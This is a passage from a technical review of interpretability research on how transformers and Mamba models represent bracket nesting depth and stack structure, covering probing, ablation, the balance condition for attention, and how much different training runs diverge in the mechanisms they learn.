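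On parity, removing the probe's direction one layer later had almost no effect. This is compatible with the patching result because patching replaces all 768 numbers in the vector, while removing one direction can leave other copies of the answer intact. Refitting the probe and removing its direction repeatedly, for up to 256 directions, reduced Mamba's above-chance accuracy on parity by 89%, compared with 1% for random directions. On Dyck-2, the same procedure reduced Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy by 92%, but removing random directions reduced it by 42%, since 256 directions make up a third of the vector.

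### Larger models with no bracket training

Jiang also probed Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B without fine-tuning them, using strings written in each model's own vocabulary. Probes recovered depth with 73% accuracy in Pythia and 76% in Mamba, compared with 9% for guessing among eleven depths. They recovered the type of the stack top at closing brackets that expose an older opener with 86% and 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In Jiang's four-layer experiment, a probe given only bracket counts scored 75% at such positions, so counting alone could explain most of the improvement over guessing unless the test strings ruled it out.

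In Pythia, depth was most readable about an eighth of the way through the layers, and the stack top just under a third of the way through. Yao and colleagues' hand-built network also computes depth before it retrieves the stack top. But Mamba, which has no attention, showed the same order, and there were only two runs.

Jiang's four-layer transformers stored the type of the stack top only if training required them to output it. At 1.4 billion parameters, this contrast disappeared once Jiang compared models at the same task accuracy, and probes read the type with 84% to 87% accuracy. Pretraining is a likely reason, because the type was already readable before any bracket training and fine-tuning on depth creates no pressure to erase it. The training target may therefore predict what a network stores much better when the network is trained from scratch than when it is pretrained.

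### Subject–verb agreement

In English, a verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns stand between them, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Sharma and colleagues tested this agreement in a new two-layer, one-head transformer with 64 numbers per position. Each sentence has one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, whose nouns are singular or plural at random. At a marker at the end, the transformer must choose the verb form that matches the subject.

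Accuracy was 99.2% to 99.4% in four training runs, regardless of the number of distractor nouns. Copying the clean vector after second-layer attention restored the whole difference in output, while copying it after the embedding restored none. In three of the runs, blocking attention from the marker to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information about the subject's grammatical number came through the first layer, so blocking only the second layer did not reduce accuracy to chance. Blocking the connection in both layers severely reduced accuracy in that run too.

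Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gap between what probes can decode and what the network uses extends to natural language. They compared a probe for the subject's grammatical number with a probe for the number of distractors. The first was at least 99% accurate both in- and out-of-distribution. The second worked in-distribution, but its R² fell to −12.3 out-of-distribution.

The distractor count is a weak stand-in for depth, though. If every phrase has the same number of words, the position of the final marker determines the count. The probe could then read the count from the position vector without the network having counted anything, and would fail on unfamiliar positions. The count also doesn't help the network with its task, whereas depth can help a bracket network find the right opener. Finally, a network may use a variable even when a probe for it fails, and the paper reports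 no ablation of the count.

The task may not require hierarchy. If the subject always comes before the phrases, as in the example, a head could solve every sentence by attending to the same early position. Sharma and colleagues take the equal accuracy across distractor counts as evidence against a positional shortcut, but this shortcut would produce the same result. The experiment so far supports the finding that one attention connection can carry the answer, but it provides little evidence about nested English clauses.

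### Trees in chat and reasoning models

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for the shortest path between nodes of a small binary tree drawn in the prompt. It then probed the vectors at the node labels in the answer for depth and tree distance. Probes trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 still predicted distance well on trees of depth 3 and 4, but the correlation for depth fell to about 0.2 to 0.3. In the bracket networks, probes for both variables had transferred poorly. Removing hierarchical information has also given a different result in larger models.

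Removing six directions found by the probes from a middle-to-late layer of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model sharply reduced its accuracy. Removing a few such directions from the bracket networks had almost no effect, but that edit came after the last attention step. In the reasoning model, many layers followed the edit, which was applied throughout the written reasoning.

The drop in accuracy may not be specific to hierarchy, because removing the six directions along which the model's reasoning vectors vary most reduced accuracy by about as much. Dawes and colleagues also fit their probes only within the ten directions of greatest variance, so the ablation probably removed much of the signal whatever the probes were trained to predict.

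The effects were less consistent on more natural material. For school mathematics problems, a language model labelled how the reasoning steps depended on one another, and probes predicted depth with correlations of about 0.5. Removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. The accuracy of a chat model of the same size fell by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for random directions.

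### Nesting depth in code

The most obvious way to probe ordinary language models for bracket depth is to use source code, but few researchers seem to have done this. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) lists syntactic structure, identifiers and semantic equivalence as the subjects of earlier probing work on code models. Apart from a test by Jiang, no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have probed a language model for bracket or indentation depth in code and reported the probe's accuracy.

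Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on Python functions, keeping their original token vectors. A script labeled each token with a running count that rose by one at every opening bracket and fell by one at every closing bracket. The script also counted brackets inside comments and strings, which don't nest, so Jiang calls the variable "bracket counting".

Probes scored 85.9% for Pythia and 81.6% for Mamba at the input layer. Most code is shallow, so a probe can score well by learning which tokens usually appear outside brackets. Pythia came within a percentage point of its best score 55% of the way through its layers, earlier than Mamba at 83%, as on Dyck-2. Jiang draws no conclusion about how readable depth is overall and reports no ablations for this task.

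A stronger test would compare identical tokens at different depths, such as the `x` in `f(x` and in `g(f(x`, and score each depth separately. Indentation would need a different control because the spaces at the start of each line of Python code show its level, so a model can copy the level from a nearby token without counting.

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence about counting in code. In the Python network, they traced a head that averages a signal for opening square brackets. The average depends on length as well as depth. Two openers in 20 tokens give the same value as one opener in 10, so a long nested list can look like a short flat one.

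Gao and colleagues confirmed this weakness in the full network, which wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket. They also made it close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary dense networks of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. These networks evidently rely on something like the ratio of opening brackets to text length, which has the same ambiguity as the ratio d/i in the hand-built bracket networks.

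### More heads and more clues

With one head per layer, blocking a single connection can remove the only route to the right opener. With many heads, several may fetch the same bracket, so blocking the connection in one of them could have little effect even if the model depends on the information. Jiang found this kind of redundancy in the first layer of four-layer transformers trained to output depth, where all four heads averaged over the prefix in almost the same way and gave nearly equal weight to unclosed openers. The fourth agreement run had two routes even with only one head per layer. In a larger model, researchers would need to block a connection in groups of heads and layers before concluding that it doesn't matter.

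Ordinary text also offers clues that random bracket strings lack. In code, line breaks, indentation and familiar function calls often suggest which bracket comes next, and a single token such as `]]` can change the depth by two. A model could use these clues on most examples and count only when they are missing, so average accuracy on real code would be a poor measure of counting. A test of counting needs examples in which the clues suggest the wrong depth, as the comments written by Gao and colleagues do.

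## Can equally accurate models solve the task differently?

Two transformers can predict brackets equally well but distribute their attention very differently. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can predict Dyck-(k, m) with many different second-layer attention patterns, including one that spreads attention evenly over the whole prefix. They also trained many small networks, and most did not learn stack-like attention, in which each position attends almost entirely to the top of its stack.

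### Matched pairs must cancel

The proof assumes a first layer whose output at each position depends only on the token there and its depth. The second layer computes attention over these vectors and applies layer normalisation directly to the attention output.

Consider a closer at position i that leaves at least one bracket open. The softmax divides all the attention weights by the same total, and the layer normalisation removes any such common factor. What matters is therefore the sum, over all positions j up to i, of

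e^s(i, j) · v(j)

where s(i, j) is the attention score and v(j) is the value vector.

Once a bracket has opened and closed, it has no effect on which tokens are legal. Wen and colleagues show that a network of this kind can be perfect at every length only if an opener o and its closer c cancel in the sum:

e^s(i, o) · v(o) + e^s(i, c) · v(c) = 0

The two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths:

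s(i, o) − s(i, c) = ln( |v(c)| / |v(o)| )

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i. The gap between an opener's score and its closer's score must therefore be the same for every closer that does the attending. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. Writing x for the first layer's output and K and Q for the key and query matrices, it becomes

(x_o − x_c)ᵀ Kᵀ Q (x_a − x_b) = 0

for every matched pair o and c and any two closers a and b that leave a bracket open.

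The proof works by inserting matched pairs. Suppose each pair leaves a small remainder r instead of cancelling. Inserting β copies of the pair earlier in the string changes the attention output from v to v + βr, and layer normalisation rescales it to

(v + βr) / |v + βr|

As β grows, this approaches r/|r|, which contains nothing from v. But the current token is a closer, so v was the only source for the type of the stack top.

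For example, take two directions that the mean subtraction in layer normalisation doesn't affect. Let v be (1, 0) when the stack top is round and (0, 1) when it is square, and suppose each extra matched pair adds r = (0.1, 0.1). With no extra pairs, the two vectors are 1.41 apart. After 1,000 extra pairs, they normalise to (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711), which are only 0.01 apart. The network will make nearly the same prediction for both, although inserting matched pairs never changes which closer is legal.

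Conversely, if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the second layer has a six-layer MLP, any attention scores that satisfy the condition allow perfect prediction.

Training strings have a limited length N, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the loss is close enough to its minimum, the remainder from a matched pair can be at most C/N times the size of the attention output for certain short prefixes. Longer training strings therefore require closer cancellation. The constant C depends on the depth limit, the loss and how sharply the second MLP responds to its input.

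### Perfect prediction with even attention

If every attention score is zero, an opener and its closer always have equal scores, so the balance condition holds. The second layer then adds up all the value vectors with equal weight. Wen and colleagues give each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction. An opener adds 1 along its direction, and its closer subtracts 1 along the same direction.

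| Position | Token | Depth | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | +1 to round at depth 1 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | +1 to square at depth 2 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | −1 to square at depth 2 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | +1 to curly at depth 2 |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | +1 to round at depth 3 |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | −1 to round at depth 3 |

At position 6, only "round at depth 1" and "curly at depth 2" are left. The current depth is 2, so the MLP selects "curly" and predicts `}`. The sum contains every open bracket and its depth, so a single position holds the whole stack. The two-layer network of Yao and colleagues retrieves only the top bracket.

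This network can also use uniform attention in its first layer, with a start token and no position vectors. Wen and colleagues confirmed that training can find such solutions. They forced attention to be uniform, trained the other weights, and reached more than 99% accuracy.

The simplified first layer makes perfect stack-like attention impossible, which affects how we should read some of the experiments. Compare these two prefixes:

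`[ ] ( ( )` and `( ) [ ( )`

Both prefixes end with `)` at depth 1, and both contain a `[` and a `(` that opened at depth 1. The first layer gives these tokens the same vectors in both prefixes, so the second layer must divide its attention between them in the same ratio. But the stack top is `(` in the first prefix and `[` in the second. A head needs position to find the latest opener, and this first layer leaves position out. Wen and colleagues point out that a less restricted first layer can only add solutions, including stack-like attention. Evidence about what training favours must therefore come from networks in which both layers are trained.

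### How much trained networks differ

Most of the networks Wen and colleagues trained have two layers, one head and 50 numbers per position. They learned from Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens, and all reached at least 97% accuracy on closers. This threshold is fairly lenient because, with two bracket types and roughly half of all openers closing immediately, a network that only copied the type of the preceding opener would score about 75%.

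To compare two attention patterns A and B on the same string, Wen and colleagues add up the squared differences between their weights:

variation(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²

They averaged this over networks from 40 random initialisations, all run on the prefix `[[[[]]]](((())))`.

| Networks compared | Average variation in the second layer |
|---|---|
| Both layers trained, with a position code | 2.20 |
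| Both layers trained, without a position code | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to a one-hot code for token and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

Attention patterns can differ by more than the random value, because random patterns spread their weight over many positions, which keeps the differences small. Two heads that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2 at a single query, so the total over 16 tokens could reach about 30. The values of 2.20 and 2.27 mean that trained heads differ from one another almost as much as diffuse random patterns do.

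The differences were larger in a follow-up with two or three bracket types and maximum depths of 4 or 8. In two-layer networks, the second layer's variation was between 7.0 and 9.3 on strings of 19 tokens, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. Values this far above random suggest that the heads concentrate their attention on different positions. When Wen and colleagues trained on prefixes instead of complete strings, the variation was 11.9 with a position code and 14.5 without. Some of those networks attended mainly to the current position and others mainly to the first.

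In contrast, the first layer varied little across the follow-up networks (0.05 to 0.23), and its attention was close to uniform in the three-layer ones. A layer that counts brackets by averaging over the prefix would look like this. The networks thus seem to start the same way and diverge afterwards. The divergence may come from how the first layer writes depth and position into its output, since fixing that output almost removes the variation in the second layer.

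That explanation is incomplete because networks with a fixed first layer also learned different patterns when Wen and colleagues changed the depth code or the learning rate.

### Longer strings separate the runs

Networks that are equally accurate on strings of the training length can differ widely in accuracy on longer ones. Wen and colleagues tested networks with a fixed first layer on prefixes of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length. They measured each network's balance violation, the average remainder from a matched pair relative to the reference signal in the C/N bound. Networks with larger violations were less accurate on the long strings.

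They then put a block of nested pairs in front of a string during training and penalised any change in the network's predictions for the string itself. This reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on long strings. In networks trained on prefixes, the link between violation and accuracy disappeared, but the penalty still helped. The penalty directly trains the network to ignore completed brackets, so it can help even when the violation doesn't predict accuracy.

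Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained transformers to predict the set of legal next tokens at every position and scored whole strings. In one experiment, four-layer networks with four heads learned from strings of up to 256 bracket pairs and were tested on strings of the same length. In another, networks learned from strings of 8 to 32 pairs and had to exceed 90% accuracy at every length up to 256. There they tried three network sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random seeds, for 135 runs per language.

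| Language | Trained and tested at the same length | Trained on up to 32 pairs, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | Solved at every length | No run succeeded |
| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | Solved at every length | No run succeeded |
| Dyck-1, no depth limit | Solved up to 64 pairs | 1 run of 135 succeeded |
| Dyck-2, no depth limit | Solved up to 64 pairs | No run succeeded |

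The successful run had a start token and no position encoding. Four other runs with the same settings but different seeds failed. Altabaa and colleagues note that a simple counting program solves Dyck-1 at every length and compiles into a transformer with uniform attention. The successful network may have learned something similar, but its accuracy alone can't confirm this.

The network generalised only on the unlimited language, which requires it to detect only depth zero. With a limit of 4, it must also tell depth 3 from depth 4 at every length. A network that stores only the ratio of depth to position could detect depth zero on long strings but fail to make that distinction.

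### What a depth probe can't distinguish

Wen and colleagues assume that depth is readable in the networks they analyse, and a linear probe can read it from all three encodings they tried. A depth probe on the first layer would therefore score 100% whether the second layer finds the stack top by matching depths, sums the whole prefix with equal weights, or does something in between.

Other measurements would distinguish the first two cases. The table compares Yao and colleagues' two-layer network, which matches depths, with the even-attention network.

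| Measurement | Depth-matching network | Even-attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Depth probe after the first layer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Attention weight on the stack top at position t | Close to 1 | 1/(t + 1), counting the start token |
| Probe for lower stack elements after second-layer attention | Fails | Succeeds |
| Blocking attention to the stack top | Wrong closer | Wrong closer |
| Blocking attention to a closer whose pair was at the current depth | Almost no effect | Leaves a closed bracket in the sum, next to the open one |

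Both networks need the opener's value vector, so blocking attention to the stack top is a poor way to distinguish them. Blocking attention to completed brackets works better. In the worked string, blocking the `]` at position 3 leaves both "square" and "curly" at depth 2, and the even-attention network can't determine which is still open.

The proposed test of swapping in a vector from a shallower position may not distinguish a depth-matching network from the even-attention network by the predicted closer alone. In the earlier example, where `( [ { [ ] [ ]` receives a vector that carries depth 1, a depth-matching network would predict `)`. The even-attention network would also predict `)`, because its attention weights would stay the same but its MLP would use the new depth to select the slot for depth 1, which holds "round". The predicted closer can therefore show that depth matters after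 the first layer, but only the attention weights can show that depth affects where the head attends.

An attention pattern can look meaningful without contributing to the output. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket strings. Its attention seemed to focus on closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying. The residual stream already carries each token to the output, so the network can copy without using attention.

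### Why the Dyck-(20, 10) networks agree

The networks that Sharma and colleagues trained look very different, since almost all of their second-layer attention goes to the stack top. Sharma and colleagues trained three more networks on Dyck-(20, 10) and two more on Dyck-(40, 18) with new random seeds, and describe the mechanism as stable across seeds.

The exception is a run that reached comparable long-distance accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. It can't simply have found the stack top one layer earlier. First-layer queries and keys contain only a token and its position. Consider

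`[ ( { } )` and `[ ( { ( )`

Both strings have `[` at position 1, `{` at position 3 and `)` at position 5. A first-layer head at position 5 must therefore divide its attention between positions 1 and 3 in the same ratio in both strings. But the stack top is at position 1 in the first string and at position 3 in the second. The rest of this network must have helped choose between the two positions, perhaps by a method closer to adding and cancelling. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the solution is unique.

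The two groups of researchers used similar architectures, but almost everything else differed.

| Possible reason | Wen and colleagues, mostly no stack-like attention | Sharma and colleagues, mostly stack-like attention | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bracket types | 2 or 3 | 20 to 40 | Only within each range |
| Maximum depth | 4 or 8 | 10 to 18 | Only within each range |
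| Length of training strings | Under 28 tokens | 22 to 512 tokens on Dyck-(20, 10) | No |
| Training time | Until convergence | 300,000 to 500,000 steps | In part |
| Position vectors | A linear code or none | Learned | Linear code against none |
| Number of layers | 2 or 3 | 2 | Yes, by Wen and colleagues |

Training time is an unlikely explanation, because attention to the stack top levels off early in the training run that Sharma and colleagues plot. Adding a third layer didn't make the runs agree either, and that layer's attention varied even more between runs than the second's, with values of about 24 to 26. Removing the linear position code barely changed the variation, but no one has compared the linear code with learned position vectors in the same set-up. The start token can matter, since Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-like attention only in the network that had one. But it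 isn't enough by itself, because the networks of Wen and colleagues also had one.

The number of types is a stronger candidate. The even-attention network needs one slot for each combination of type and depth, which is 8 slots for Dyck-(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck-(20, 10). Sharma and colleagues use at most 64 numbers per position, so 200 slots would have to overlap and interfere. A depth-matching head copies only one bracket type and needs far less room. Altabaa and colleagues prove a related result for a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m. If the number of layers and the precision stay fixed, the width required with uniform attention grows roughly as 2ᵐ, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width that grows only in proportion to m.

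Longer strings could have the same effect. With even attention, the stack top gets only about 1/500 of the weight in a 500-token string, and small errors in cancelling hundreds of matched pairs can hide it. If C stayed the same, the C/N bound would make the tolerance for such errors about 18 times smaller at 512 tokens than at 28. A head that gives completed pairs almost no weight largely avoids this problem.

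A factorial experiment could separate these two explanations by training the same two-layer network with 2 or 20 bracket types, on short or long strings, with perhaps 40 seeds per condition. The attention weight on the stack top would show which factor makes the runs agree. A probe for the second stack element, applied right after second-layer attention, would show whether the remaining runs add up the whole stack.
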